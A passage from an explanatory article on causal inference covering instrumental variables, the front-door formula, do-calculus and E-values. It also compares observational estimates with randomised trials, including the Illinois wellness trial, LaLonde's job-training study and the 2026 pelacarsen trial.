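| Takes it either way | 10% | 80% | 80% |
| Never takes it | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| Everyone | 100% | 53% | 47% |

Of the 800 people who took the drug, 520 (65%) recovered, compared with 480 (40%) of the 1,200 who did not take it. This 25-point difference is not the drug's effect, because comparing people by what they took brings back the confounding that assignment by coin flip removed. People who never take the drug are in worse health than the rest, and those who take it whatever their assignment do unusually well.

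Comparing people by what they were assigned, which trialists call an intention-to-treat analysis, avoids this. The difference of 6 percentage points between 53% and 47% correctly estimates the effect of assigning the drug, not of taking it. This may be the figure an official needs to predict the result of offering the drug, if people outside the trial would behave the same way.

Dropout causes a different problem, because researchers don't see the outcomes of people who leave. Suppose a useless drug has unpleasant side effects. Each arm of the trial has 1,000 people, half of them frail. In both arms, 40% of the frail and 80% of the others recover. If 300 frail people leave the drug arm and nobody else leaves, 480 of the remaining 700 recover (69%), compared with 600 of 1,000 (60%) in the other arm. Staying in the trial depends on both the drug and frailty, so it is a collider. By the same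 worst-case reasoning as for the kidney stones, the true recovery rate in the drug arm lies between 48% and 78%, depending on how many of the 300 recovered. This interval includes the other arm's 60%.

### Instrumental variables

Even with non-compliance, we can use the trial in the table to find the drug's effect on compliers, the participants who take the drug if assigned it and not otherwise. Assignment affects recovery only among compliers, because everyone else would make the same choice in either arm. The 6-point difference is therefore the share of compliers times the drug's effect on them.

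The share of compliers is also visible. In the drug arm 70% take the drug and in the other arm 10% do, so 60% of participants are compliers. The effect on them is

(53% − 47%) / (70% − 10%) = 6 / 60 = 10 percentage points

which matches the table.

Assignment serves here as an instrumental variable, or instrument. An instrument must meet three conditions:

- It affects the treatment.
- It has no causes in common with the outcome.
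- It affects the outcome only through the treatment.

The division also requires that nobody does the opposite of what the instrument encourages, for example by taking the drug only if *not* assigned it. In 1994, Guido Imbens and Joshua Angrist showed that under these assumptions the ratio is the average effect among compliers, which economists call the local average treatment effect.

We can't identify individual compliers, because a participant who was assigned the drug and took it might have taken it anyway. The ratio also doesn't measure how the drug would affect the other 40% of participants. If we fill in their missing outcomes with the best and worst possibilities, the average effect in the whole trial lies between −5 and +35 points. The trial has narrowed the interval from 100 points wide to 40, which matches the percentage of participants who are not compliers.

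Instruments also occur outside trials. If a government chose towns by lottery for an ice cream subsidy, the subsidy could be an instrument for estimating the effect of sales on crime, even though sales would still depend on the weather. The textbook *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) has a chapter on Mendelian randomisation, which uses inherited genes as instruments.

The third condition is usually the hardest to defend, and small violations matter most when an instrument is weak. Suppose an instrument raises uptake of a treatment by only 2 percentage points and also raises the recovery rate by 1 point through some other route. The estimated effect from the ratio would then be 50 points even if the treatment did nothing.

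### The front-door formula

Observational data can also be enough when a hidden confounder rules out adjustment, if researchers have measured the mechanism through which the treatment works. *The Effects of Interventions* uses invented data on 800,000 people at high risk of lung cancer, half of them smokers:

| Group | People | With cancer | Share with cancer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smokers with tar in their lungs | 380,000 | 57,000 | 15% |
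| Smokers without tar | 20,000 | 2,000 | 10% |
| Non-smokers with tar | 20,000 | 19,000 | 95% |
| Non-smokers without tar | 380,000 | 342,000 | 90% |

The numbers are deliberately absurd. Cancer is present in 14.75% of smokers and 90.25% of non-smokers, so smoking looks highly protective. The assumed graph is

smoking → tar → cancer, and smoking ← genotype → cancer

where nobody has measured the genotype. Because of the path through the genotype, comparing smokers with non-smokers does not give the effect of smoking, and there is nothing to adjust for. But each arrow in the chain through tar can be estimated separately.

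1. Smoking and tar have no common cause in the graph, so the effect of smoking on tar can be read directly from the data. Tar is present in 95% of smokers and 5% of non-smokers.
2. Tar and cancer are confounded only through smoking, so adjusting for smoking gives the effect of tar. Half the people smoke, so P(cancer | do(tar)) = (0.5 × 0.15) + (0.5 × 0.95) = 0.55, and P(cancer | do(no tar)) = (0.5 × 0.10) + (0.5 × 0.90) = 0.50.
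3. Chaining the two gives P(cancer | do(smoking)) = (0.95 × 0.55) + (0.05 × 0.50) = 0.5475, and P(cancer | do(no smoking)) = (0.05 × 0.55) + (0.95 × 0.50) = 0.5025.

Smoking therefore raises the cancer rate by 4.5 points, although the rate in the data is 75.5 points lower among smokers. The gap is −40 points for smoking and +40 for not smoking. With M for the mediator, here tar, the general formula is

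P(y | do(t)) = Σ_m P(m | t) Σ_t′ P(y | m, t′) P(t′)

where t′ runs over all the values of the treatment.

The front-door formula, named for the arrows leading out of the treatment, requires that the treatment affects the outcome only through the mediator, that nothing confounds the treatment with the mediator, and that adjusting for the treatment removes all confounding between the mediator and the outcome. All three conditions are doubtful for real smokers. Smoke contains carcinogens that might cause cancer without leaving tar, and a job in a polluted place could affect smoking, tar and cancer.

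### Do-calculus

Pearl's do-calculus is a set of three rules for replacing expressions that contain do() with expressions that don't. For any sets of variables T, Z, W and outcome Y:

1. An observation can be dropped: P(y | do(t), z, w) = P(y | do(t), w).
2. An intervention can be exchanged for an observation: P(y | do(t), do(z), w) = P(y | do(t), z, w).
3. An intervention can be dropped: P(y | do(t), do(z), w) = P(y | do(t), w).

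Each rule applies if T and W together block every path between Z and Y in an altered version of the causal graph. Rule 1 removes the arrows into T. Rule 2 also removes the arrows out of Z, so that only back-door paths from Z remain. Rule 3 removes the arrows into T and the arrows into Z, except those into any variables in Z that are causes of W.

In the smoking example, rule 2 gives P(tar | do(smoking)) = P(tar | smoking) because, once the arrow from smoking to tar is removed, the only path between them runs through the genotype and cancer, and cancer is a collider that blocks it. Rule 3 gives P(cancer | do(smoking), do(tar)) = P(cancer | do(tar)) because smoking affects cancer only through tar. Repeated steps like these produce the front-door formula and, when the back-door criterion holds, the adjustment formula.

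The rules of do-calculus are complete, meaning that if the causal graph and the observational probabilities determine an interventional probability, some sequence of the rules and ordinary probability algebra will produce a formula for it. Yimin Huang and Marco Valtorta proved this in 2006, as did Ilya Shpitser and Pearl. *Identification of Conditional Interventional Distributions* (Shpitser and Pearl, 2012) extends the result to effects among people with given characteristics. Its algorithm returns either a formula or the part of the graph that makes one impossible.

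When no formula gives P(Y | do(T=t)) from the graph and the observational probabilities, there are two models that share both but have different interventional probabilities. The simplest case is a treatment that affects an outcome and shares a hidden cause with it. Bareinboim and colleagues construct two such models. In both, half the cases have T=1, and a quarter of those have Y=1. Setting T to 1 for every case gives Y=1 in 62.5% of cases in one model and 25% in the other. Only a further assumption or an experiment could show which model is right.

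Intuition is a poor guide to which graphs allow a formula. In one, known as the napkin graph, W affects Z, Z affects T, and T affects Y, while W shares one hidden cause with T and another with Y. Adjusting for W opens a path between the two hidden causes, and leaving W alone keeps open the path that runs from T through Z and W to Y. There is no mediator for the front-door formula either. Pearl tried all his usual shortcuts on it without success, until Bareinboim suggested the do-calculus. The solution is to consider an intervention on Z first. Adjusting for W gives the effects of do(z) on T and Y, and once Z is set, the remaining association between T and Y is causal:

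P(y | do(t)) = Σ_w P(y, t | z, w) P(w) / Σ_w P(t | z, w) P(w)

Do-calculus is complete only relative to a given graph. Its rules can't be used to check whether the graph is right, and they don't use knowledge that the graph does not express. For example, in the graph of a trial with non-compliance, hidden causes affect both the drug taken and recovery, so do-calculus gives no formula for the drug's average effect. The ratio gives the effect on compliers only, and it depends on the extra assumption, which the graph does not express, that nobody does the opposite of their assignment.

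### Smoking and lung cancer

In the 1950s, researchers had to interpret a very strong association without a randomized trial, an instrumental variable or a causal graph that everyone accepted. Richard Doll and Austin Bradford Hill in Britain, and several groups in the United States, had found that cigarette smokers developed lung cancer far more often than non-smokers. Fisher suggested that a genotype might cause both smoking and cancer, because identical twins resembled each other in their smoking habits more than fraternal twins did. He also suggested that the early stages of lung cancer might lead people to smoke. *The Effects of Interventions* notes that the tobacco industry promoted the genetic theory to hold off anti-smoking laws in the years before 1970. Decision theorists still use a version of the genetic theory as a puzzle.

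To explain the association without any effect of smoking, the genotype would need strong links to both smoking and lung cancer. In a 1959 review of the evidence, Jerome Cornfield and five co-authors worked out how strong those links would have to be. They took the risk of lung cancer to be nine times as high in cigarette smokers as in non-smokers, a risk ratio of 9.

Suppose smoking has no effect and the genotype multiplies the risk by k. If a share p₁ of smokers and p₀ of non-smokers carry it, the risk ratio between smokers and non-smokers is

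(1 + (k − 1) p₁) / (1 + (k − 1) p₀)

This ratio can never exceed p₁/p₀, however large k is, so to produce a ratio of 9 the genotype must be at least nine times as common in smokers as in non-smokers. If 10% of non-smokers carried it, at least 90% of smokers would have to, and if 12% of non-smokers carried it, the ratio would fall short of 9 even if every smoker did. The ratio can't exceed k either, so the genotype must also multiply the risk of lung cancer at least ninefold. Cornfield and his co-authors pointed out that nobody had found or proposed such a factor.

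Other evidence also suggested that smoking causes lung cancer. The risk rose with the number of cigarettes smoked and fell after people quit, and lung cancer had become much more common within a few decades, too quickly for a change in genes to explain. A defender of the genetic theory would need a separate explanation for each of these facts.

Fisher was right that some genes affect both smoking and lung cancer. In 2008, three research groups reported a variant on chromosome 15 that is associated with heavier smoking and raises the odds of lung cancer by roughly 30% per copy. Cornfield's argument implies that a variant this weak could not produce a risk ratio of 2, let alone 9.

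### E-values

Cornfield's inequality sets a minimum for each of the genotype's two links separately. A real confounder would need more than the minimum on at least one of them. Let a be the ratio p₁/p₀. For given values of a and k, the risk ratio is highest when every smoker carries the genotype, and it then equals

a × k / (a + k − 1)

If a is 9, no finite k is enough to reach a risk ratio of 9. If a is 12, k must be 33.

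In 2017, Tyler VanderWeele and Peng Ding proposed summarising this in one number, the E-value. It is the strength that both links would need if they were equally strong. Setting a and k to the same value E and solving for the observed risk ratio RR gives

E = RR + √(RR × (RR − 1))

For smoking, with a risk ratio of 9, the E-value is 9 + √72, or about 17.5. To explain the whole association, a hidden confounder linked equally strongly to smoking and lung cancer would have to be about 17.5 times as common in smokers as in nonsmokers and multiply the risk of lung cancer by about 17.5. A risk ratio of 1.5 has an E-value of about 2.4, and confounders of that strength are much easier to imagine.

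E-values have become common in medical papers, but they have drawn several objections. *A First Course in Causal Inference* notes as one limitation that an E-value is only a transformation of the risk ratio. Two studies with a risk ratio of 2 have the same E-value of 3.4, even if one adjusted for every plausible confounder and the other for none. John Ioannidis and two colleagues argued in 2019 that E-values therefore add no information to the estimate and are easy to misread. An E-value gives the strength a confounder would need to explain away the association, but judging whether such a confounder is likely to exist requires knowledge of the subject.

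A confounder can explain away an association even if one of its links, to the treatment or to the outcome, is weaker than the E-value, as long as the other is strong enough. In the kidney stone records, the overall success rate was 1.06 times as high for treatment B as for A, which gives an E-value of 1.31. Within each treatment group, small stones were at most 1.28 times as likely as large ones to be treated successfully, which is below the E-value. Stone size still reversed the comparison, because small stones were 3.1 times as common among patients who had B as among those who had A. The E-value also depends on whether we count successes or failures, and counting failures in the same records gives 1.84.

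An E-value concerns only confounding, so a high one doesn't rule out selection bias or reverse causation. The figure of 17.5 therefore doesn't count against Fisher's suggestion that early lung cancer makes people smoke. A better argument against it is that most smokers start in their teens or twenties, decades before the disease usually appears.

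## How large the gap has been when measured

For many treatments, researchers have both a randomised trial and observational data on the same question, so they can estimate the gap by subtracting one result from the other. Most of these studies compare treated with untreated people, so they measure how far the observed difference between the groups is from the causal effect, rather than the gap between P(Y | T=t) and P(Y | do(T=t)) for a single value t. Many use average outcomes, such as mean medical spending in dollars, instead of probabilities, but the same definitions apply.

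### A wellness programme at the University of Illinois

Workplace wellness programmes, which offer employees health checks, exercise classes and similar benefits, cover more than 50 million workers in the United States. A 2010 review by Katherine Baicker, David Cutler and Zirui Song found that medical costs fell by $3.27 for every dollar spent on the programmes. Most studies, however, compare employees who chose to take part with those who did not.

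*What Do Workplace Wellness Programs Do?* (Jones, Molitor and Reif, 2019) reports a trial at the University of Illinois at Urbana-Champaign. The researchers invited 12,459 employees, and 4,834 joined by completing a survey. They randomly chose 3,300 of these to be offered a two-year programme with a health screening, an online questionnaire about their habits, weekly activities, paid time off to attend and rewards of $50 to $650. The other 1,534 could not take part in the programme.

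Fifty-six percent of the employees who got the offer completed the screening and the questionnaire in the first year. Insurance records for the 13 months before the programme show that these participants were already spending $115 a month less on medical care than the employees who turned the offer down. That is $1,384 a year, or about a quarter of average spending. Participants were also 9 percentage points more likely to have entered a local running event, and they used the campus gym on two more days a year.

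Participants were not healthier in every respect. They had taken slightly more sick leave and were more likely to have had some medical spending. The programme attracted few people who spent nothing and few who spent very heavily. Because a few very expensive patients account for so much of total spending, the lack of heavy spenders had the larger effect on the average.

Jones and his co-authors then estimated the programme's first-year effects in two ways. The observational estimate follows earlier studies in comparing participants with non-participants, here among the 3,300 who got the offer. The randomised estimate uses the random offer as an instrument for taking part. Nobody without an offer could join, so the resulting effect on compliers is also the effect on all participants. The figures "with controls" adjust for variables that an automatic method picked from a long list that included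 survey answers and the previous year's outcomes.

| First-year outcome | Observational | Observational, with controls | Randomised | Randomised, with controls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical spending per month | −$137 | −$104 | +$18 | +$52 |
| Entered the 2017 running event | +5.9 points | +2.4 points | +0.3 points | −1.1 points |
| Days at the campus gym per year | +3.5 | +2.2 | −0.1 | +0.8 |
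| Left the job | −8.0 points | −6.3 points | −2.2 points | −2.3 points |
| Ever had a health screening | +7.3 points | +6.1 points | +6.0 points | +5.6 points |
| Thinks management gives priority to health | −0.4 points | −0.7 points | +8.7 points | +7.7 points |

An analyst with only the observational data would conclude that, even after adjustment, the programme saves more than $1,200 a year per participant and makes people exercise more and stay in their jobs. Earlier observational studies had reported similar results. The randomised estimates for these outcomes are all close enough to zero that they could be due to chance. For spending with controls, the 99% confidence interval around the randomised estimate runs from a saving of $101 a month to an extra cost of $205, which just excludes the observational saving of $104. The 95% interval still includes savings of up to $64 a month.

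The difference between participants and non-participants is the effect on participants plus the baseline difference between the two groups. For spending without controls, the difference of −$137 a month is an effect of $18 plus a baseline difference of −$155. Participants would have spent about $155 a month less than non-participants even without the programme, a somewhat larger gap than the $115 of the previous year.

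For spending, the gap between the observational and randomised estimates was $155 without controls and $156 with them. The controls moved the observational estimate a quarter of the way to zero, but they also moved the randomised estimate by about the same amount. These figures are imprecise, and their near equality is partly luck, but there is no evidence that the controls removed any bias from the spending estimate. They removed more than half of the bias for gym visits, and about a third for the running event and leaving the job.

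The last two rows of the table differ from the others. The two methods agree about health screenings, since a screening was part of the programme. They disagree about whether management gives priority to health, where the observational estimate misses an effect instead of showing a false one. The offer alone probably persuaded people that management cared, whether or not they took it up. Comparing participants with non-participants would not reveal this, because both had received the offer. If so, the instrument also affects the outcome by a route other than participation, and the 8.7 points are partly an effect of the offer itself. The 5.7-point difference between people with and without an offer does not have this problem.

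Jones and his co-authors collected 112 estimates from earlier studies of medical spending and absence from work. The 95% confidence intervals from their own trial exclude 94 of them. Confounding cannot fully explain this, because the intervals also exclude 21 of the 22 estimates that came from earlier randomised trials. They also suspect publication bias, and calculate that studies without a statistically significant result were about a third as likely to be published as studies reporting significant savings. In a second large trial, Song and Baicker randomly assigned whole worksites and also found no effect on medical spending after 18 months.

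After 30 months, the employees who had received an offer were spending $75 a month less than the others, or $40 less with controls. Both differences could be due to chance, but they are more consistent with a benefit that develops slowly than the first-year figures are.

Although the programme did not cause the participants' lower spending, an employer could still profit from it by attracting or keeping more people like them. Jones and colleagues calculated that raising the share of such people in the workforce by 4.3 percentage points would pay for the whole programme. But they found no effect on who stayed at the university, and they could not measure an effect on recruitment with their design.

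### Job training and LaLonde's comparison

The economist Robert LaLonde had run the same kind of test decades earlier, in 1986. He used a randomised trial of a job training programme, National Supported Work, to check the statistical methods economists used when they had no trial. Imbens and Xu (2025) describe the study and reanalyse its data in *Comparing Experimental and Nonexperimental Methods*. The programme gave people with very poor job prospects up to a year of training in small groups, then helped them find work. The men were former drug addicts, former offenders and high school dropouts, and the women were on welfare.

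The trial showed that training raised 1978 earnings by about $886 for men and $851 for women. LaLonde then replaced the trial's control group with people from two national surveys, as an economist without a trial would have had to do. He tried seven regression methods and six comparison groups. Many of the estimates were large and negative, so training appeared to lower earnings. The estimates also varied widely between methods, and tests of model fit gave little help in choosing a method.

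Rajeev Dehejia and Sadek Wahba later worked with a subset of the men for whom earnings in 1974 were also on record. In this group the trial's estimate is $1,794. The raw differences between the 185 trainees and each comparison group were:

| Comparison group | Difference in 1975 earnings, before training | Difference in 1978 earnings, after training |
|---|---|---|
| The trial's control group | about +$260 | +$1,794 |
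| Current Population Survey (15,922 men) | −$12,118 | −$8,497 |
| Panel Study of Income Dynamics (2,490 men) | −$17,531 | −$15,204 |

The men in the surveys were older and better educated than the trainees, and most were married and employed. The trainees earned far less than these men both before and after the training.

Subtracting the earlier difference from the later one still overstates the effect. It gives $3,621 with the first survey and $2,327 with the second, compared with about $1,530 when the same subtraction uses the trial's own control group. One reason is that people tend to enter training after an unusually bad year for earnings, which economists call the Ashenfelter dip, and part of their later recovery would have happened anyway.

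Dehejia and Wahba reported in 1999 that matching trainees with survey members who had similar propensity scores gave an estimate close to the trial's result. Imbens and Xu applied ten methods, most of them developed since LaLonde's paper, to the same data. With the first survey, every estimate was positive, and several were close to the trial's $1,794. With the second, the estimates ranged from $4 to $2,420.

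Much of the trouble comes from a lack of overlap, meaning that some trainees resemble nobody in the survey. A regression still produces an estimate for such a trainee, but only by extending a line fitted to people quite unlike him. Imbens and Xu removed the 21 trainees who resembled nobody in the first survey and matched each of the other 164 with one survey member. The ten methods then gave estimates close to one another and to the trial's estimate for the same trainees, $1,911.

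Similar trimming also brought the methods' estimates closer together with the second survey, but all of them were negative, while the trial's estimate for those trainees was +$306. Those estimates are too imprecise to rule out chance. In LaLonde's original sample of men, which lacks the 1974 earnings, trimming again brought the estimates together, but most were negative, while the benchmark was +$886. Agreement among methods therefore shows that they are estimating the same adjusted difference, but that difference may not be the effect of training.

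Imbens and Xu then ran placebo tests, which apply the same method to an outcome that the treatment cannot have affected, so the true effect is zero. They used earnings in 1975, before the training, and left the 1975 data out of the adjustment. In the trial, the estimates were close to zero. With the survey groups, all the methods gave large negative estimates, even after trimming. Either the 1975 earnings were themselves an important confounder, or something unrecorded, such as perseverance, still separated trainees from survey members with similar recorded characteristics. The test does not distinguish the two, but a researcher with no trial to compare with could have seen from it that the survey estimates might be biased.

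The first survey gave the right average effect but did less well at showing how the effect varied with trainees' characteristics. Imbens and Xu's estimates for different trainees ranged from −$236 to $3,817 with the trial data and from −$5,667 to $7,102 with the untrimmed survey data, where more than a quarter were negative. The survey's average was right because errors in both directions cancelled. Imbens and Xu describe this combination of trainees and survey as an outlier in its ability to match the trial.

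Some observational data pass the test. Imbens and Xu also reanalysed a survey of Massachusetts lottery players, which recorded their prizes and their earnings for six years before they won. Prize size was not perfectly random in the sample, probably because it was related to how many tickets people bought and whether they answered the survey. But after adjustment, it did not predict earlier earnings, which makes the estimated effect on later earnings more credible.

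### Men who took their placebo

The Coronary Drug Project, a US trial in the 1960s and 1970s, tested several drugs on men who had survived a heart attack. One was clofibrate, which lowers cholesterol. After five years, 20% of the men on clofibrate had died, compared with 21% of those on placebo, so the drug did little or nothing for survival.

The investigators also compared men who took at least 80% of their capsules with men who took fewer. In the clofibrate group, 15% of the men who took at least 80% died, compared with 25% of the others. In the placebo group, the figures were 15% and 28%. Without the placebo group, the clofibrate results would look like strong evidence that the drug works when people take it.

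This is a rare case in which we can measure the confounding without first estimating a causal effect. Inert capsules are very unlikely to nearly halve mortality, so the whole 13-point difference probably comes from the kind of men who took them. Adjusting for 40 characteristics recorded at the start of the trial still left mortality at about 16% against 26%.

For decades, researchers cited this as proof that no adjustment can make people who follow their treatment comparable with people who don't. In 2016, Eleanor Murray and Miguel Hernán reanalyzed the data and also adjusted for what happened to the men during the trial, such as new symptoms and other illnesses, because men who became sicker may have stopped taking their capsules. The difference shrank to about 2.5 percentage points, with a confidence interval that included zero. The forty original variables described the men's health only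 at the beginning of the trial, so adjusting for them left much of the difference unexplained.

### How often the two kinds of study agree

The Illinois, LaLonde and Coronary Drug Project studies are famous partly because the gap in them was large. To estimate its typical size, researchers need many comparisons chosen without regard to their results.

In RCT-DUPLICATE, a team led by Shirley Wang and Sebastian Schneeweiss at Harvard tried to reproduce 32 randomised drug trials using US health insurance claims. For each trial, they specified who would have qualified, which patients started which drug, and what counted as an outcome, and they adjusted for confounders with propensity scores. The results appeared in *JAMA* in 2023. The correlation between the claims estimates and the trial estimates was 0.82, and 66% of the claims estimates lay inside the corresponding trial's 95% confidence interval.

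Even two perfect trials of the same drug will differ by chance. If a researcher ran the same trial twice at the same size, the second estimate would fall inside the first one's 95% interval about 83% of the time. The 66% for claims data is lower than that, but not drastically lower.

The claims data allowed a close imitation of the trial in half of the 32 cases. In the rest they did not, sometimes because the trial started treatment in hospital, where claims contain few details about drugs. Among the close imitations, the correlation was 0.93 and 88% of the estimates fell inside the trial's interval, about as good as a repeated trial. Among the others, the figures were 0.53 and 50%. The team made this split after seeing the results, so it is weaker evidence than the overall figures. If it holds, much of the disagreement came from differences between the questions the two studies addressed,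 and less from confounding.

The conditions were also favourable, because many of the trials compared one drug with another for the same illness. Patients in both groups had already seen a doctor and agreed to take a drug, which removes much of the confounding by indication before any adjustment. Comparing participants with non-participants, as in Illinois, is much harder.

A 2024 Cochrane review by Ingrid Toews and colleagues combined 34 earlier reviews, each of which had compared the results of trials and observational studies across a number of medical topics. On average, the estimates from the two kinds of study differed by a ratio of 1.08, with a confidence interval from 1.01 to 1.15. If the trials found that a treatment cut the odds of an outcome by 20%, a discrepancy of this size would put the observational estimate at 14% or 26%.

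An average difference of 8% suggests little consistent bias in one direction, but any single study could still be far off, because estimates that are much too high and much too low cancel in the average, as they did for the trainees. In a smaller review in 2016, Lars Hemkens and colleagues found 16 studies that had used routine records to estimate a treatment's effect on mortality before any trial had done so. For five of them, later trials gave estimates in the opposite direction. For nine, the observational confidence interval did not include the trials' result. On average, the observational odds ratios were 31% more favourable to the treatment than the trials'.

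Part of the difference between 8% and 31% is probably due to whether the observational results came before or after the trials. Researchers who know a trial's result can, without any dishonesty, keep refining an observational analysis until it agrees. Hemkens and colleagues included only observational results that came before the trials. RCT-DUPLICATE registered its methods in advance to guard against this problem, but the results of most of its trials were already public.

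Outside medicine, the gap can be larger. Brett Gordon and colleagues, some of them at Facebook, compared 15 randomised advertising experiments with observational estimates for the same campaigns, using detailed data about the people who saw the advertisements. In half of the campaigns, every observational method missed the true percentage increase in purchases by a factor of three. The estimates were usually too high. Facebook shows advertisements to the people it expects to buy, so exposure depends on a forecast of the outcome. This kind of selection is hard to remove even with good data.

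### Famous conflicts

The best-known conflict concerns hormone therapy after menopause. In the Nurses' Health Study, an observational study of American nurses, women currently taking hormones had about 40% less coronary heart disease than women who had never taken them. In 2002, the Women's Health Initiative, a trial of 16,608 women, reported that a combination of oestrogen and progestin raised the rate by 29%. Many people concluded that observational studies can't be trusted.

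In 2008, Hernán and colleagues reanalyzed the nurses' data to answer the trial's question. They compared women who started hormones with similar women who did not, counting from the day they started. The starters had a 42% higher rate of heart disease over the first two years, although the confidence interval included no difference, and a 4% lower rate over the whole follow-up. Reanalyzing the same data removed most of the conflict with the trial. The original analysis had compared current users with others, and women who have a heart attack soon after starting hormones tend not to remain current users.

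Cases like this one are a poor guide to how often the two kinds of study disagree. People hear more about conflicts because agreement attracts little attention. Researchers also tend to run trials of treatments that look promising in observational data. Suppose there are 1,000 possible treatments, of which 100 work. Observational studies correctly pick out 80 of these, and confounding makes 90 of the 900 useless ones look beneficial. If researchers run trials of the 170 that look promising, 90 of the trials (53%) will fail, even though the observational studies were right about 890 of the 1,000 treatments.

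The selection also works in the opposite direction, because nobody runs the trial when observational evidence is overwhelming. No ethics committee would let researchers assign teenagers to smoke, so comparisons of observational studies with trials leave out smoking and lung cancer, where the observational studies were right.

### Semaglutide and Alzheimer's disease

Two recent cases show how hard it can be to interpret a conflict between observational and randomized results. Semaglutide, sold as Ozempic and Wegovy, is a drug for diabetes and obesity. In 2024, William Wang, Rong Xu and colleagues at Case Western Reserve University used the records of about a million Americans with type 2 diabetes to compare people who started semaglutide with people who started other diabetes drugs. Over three years, those on semaglutide had 40% to 70% fewer first diagnoses of Alzheimer's disease. The difference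 was largest against insulin and smallest against other drugs of the same family.

The manufacturer, Novo Nordisk, had already begun two trials, evoke and evoke+, with 3,808 people who had early Alzheimer's disease. Half took semaglutide as a tablet and half took a placebo. In November 2025, the company announced that the drug had not slowed the disease over two years, although some biological markers of Alzheimer's had improved slightly.

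These results do not directly contradict each other. The records show whether people with diabetes get a diagnosis, while the trials tested whether people who already have the disease get worse. A drug could prevent an illness and still be useless once the illness has begun, as vaccines often are. There is some randomised evidence for prevention. In three earlier trials of semaglutide and a related drug in people with diabetes, 15 people on the drugs and 32 on placebo developed dementia. These numbers are small, and the trials were designed to study heart disease.

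But prevention is unlikely to explain most of the 40% to 70% difference. Alzheimer's disease develops in the brain for ten years or more before diagnosis, so most people diagnosed within three years of starting semaglutide must already have had the disease when they started. To prevent so many of their diagnoses, the drug would have had to slow the disease in people whose condition was only slightly less advanced than that of the patients in evoke, where it had no measurable effect.

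Confounding and reverse causation are simpler explanations. Doctors usually give insulin to people whose diabetes is older and more severe, which raises the risk of dementia, and the largest difference was in the comparison with insulin. Someone whose memory is beginning to fail may also be less likely to ask for a new drug, and a doctor may be less likely to suggest one. Matching on medical records would not remove this bias, because the records contain no diagnosis yet. Semaglutide might still lower the risk of dementia somewhat in people with diabetes, for example by protecting blood vessels. A trial to settle this would have to enroll people without dementia and follow them for many years.

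### Pelacarsen and lipoprotein(a)

The second case is more troubling because the evidence before the trial was much stronger. Lipoprotein(a), or Lp(a), is a cholesterol-carrying particle whose level in the blood depends mostly on genes. People with high levels have more heart attacks. Since the level hardly changes during life and depends little on diet or habits, ordinary confounding is less of a worry than with most risk factors. Studies using inherited variants as instruments had also pointed to a causal effect. *Five Trials, Five Different Questions* describes this genetic evidence as consistent, but notes that no completed trial of a drug aimed at Lp(a) had tested it.

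Pelacarsen reduces the liver's production of the particle. The Lp(a)HORIZON trial enrolled 8,323 people with cardiovascular disease and an Lp(a) of at least 70 milligrams per decilitre, according to Gogan, Ardelean and colleagues (2026), in *Lipoprotein(a) After Myocardial Infarction*. Participants received an injection of pelacarsen or placebo every four weeks, alongside their usual treatment. The results appeared in the *New England Journal of Medicine* on 7 November 2026.

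The American Heart Association's *Lp(a) HORIZON trial* (2026) reports that pelacarsen lowered Lp(a) by an average of 78% but did not change the time to a first heart attack, stroke, urgent procedure to open a heart artery, or death from cardiovascular causes. Over almost five years, 12.3% of the people on pelacarsen had one of these events, compared with 12.1% on placebo, according to the cardiologist Almudena Castro Conde in SMC España's *Presentan los resultados fallidos del primer ensayo clínico* (2026).

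In 2018, Stephen Burgess and colleagues estimated from genetic data that a level 10 milligrams lower throughout life reduces the odds of coronary heart disease by about 6%. A 78% cut from 70 milligrams is about 55 milligrams, which corresponds to 28% lower odds. The researchers expected a smaller effect from a few years of drug treatment. By analogy with drugs that lower LDL cholesterol, a cut of 55 milligrams late in life would reduce events by roughly 13%. From the event rates alone, a 95% confidence interval for pelacarsen runs from about 10% fewer events to 15% more. This clearly excludes the 28% reduction and narrowly excludes the 13% one.

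One possible explanation, raised in NPR's *A promising new medicine against heart disease fails unexpectedly* (2026), is that Lp(a) is only a marker of something else that causes heart disease. If so, the genetic studies went wrong because the variants affect the heart by another route, which violates the third condition for an instrument. Nobody has identified such a route, and the variants lie in the gene that codes for the particle itself.

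Castro Conde favours another explanation, that lowering Lp(a) at 60, after plaque has formed in the arteries, does not have the same effect as being born with low Lp(a). The medical reference service epocrates likewise notes that genetic evidence cannot establish whether a drug will prevent events decades into the disease. In causal terms, the genetic studies estimate the effect of setting Lp(a) low from birth, while the trial estimates the effect of setting it low from late middle age, so both estimates may be right. But lowering LDL cholesterol helps people who already have heart disease within a few years, so this explanation also has to account for why it would be too late to lower Lp(a) but not LDL.

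Most participants were already receiving good care for cholesterol and blood pressure, and several experts told NPR that lowering Lp(a) may help only people whose other risks are less well controlled. Castro Conde reports no difference even among those with the highest Lp(a) levels, which gives little support to the suggestion by David Maron, a cardiologist at Stanford, that the trial should have required a higher level. CNN's *A promising drug for an inherited heart risk flops, stunning doctors* (2026) also reports essentially no difference when researchers divided patients by conditions such as diabetes or looked at separate types of event.

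Pelacarsen itself could also explain the result. The trial measures the effect of the drug, do(pelacarsen), which equals the effect of lowering Lp(a) only if the drug does nothing else that affects the heart. An unknown harm could have cancelled a benefit from lowering Lp(a), but the two would have to be almost exactly the same size, and Castro Conde notes that patients on pelacarsen had slightly fewer serious adverse events than those on placebo. She also notes that the number of patients who stopped their injections was not yet clear. If many did, the trial understates the drug's effect on people who take it.

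The observational evidence was also weaker for people like those in this trial than for the general population. Gogan and colleagues describe a 2025 analysis of 23 studies with 30,027 patients who had already had a heart attack. Patients with higher Lp(a) later had more cardiovascular events, but the association was modest. In several studies it came largely from repeat procedures on the arteries, and it was less consistent for new heart attacks and deaths. An analyst who relied on these studies, instead of those that followed healthy people, would have expected a small effect at most.

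Amgen and Eli Lilly are testing other drugs that lower Lp(a), and results should arrive over the next few years. If those drugs reduce heart attacks in similar patients, the problem was probably pelacarsen. If they also fail, it will still be unclear whether Lp(a) is harmless or treatment has to begin earlier, and only a trial in people who have not yet developed heart disease could settle that.

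## How people come to read conditional probabilities as causal effects

"People who take semaglutide develop Alzheimer's disease less often" describes a conditional probability, but someone who starts taking the drug because of it is relying on an interventional probability. In psychology experiments, people who know which variable causes which usually distinguish the two probabilities. People who know only that two things go together tend to assume causal relationships, often incorrectly.

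### Reasoning from known causes

Suppose A always causes both B and C, and either B or C is enough to cause D. D has occurred. If B had been absent without any intervention, A would have been absent too, because A always causes B. But if someone had prevented B, its absence would be no evidence about whether A occurred.

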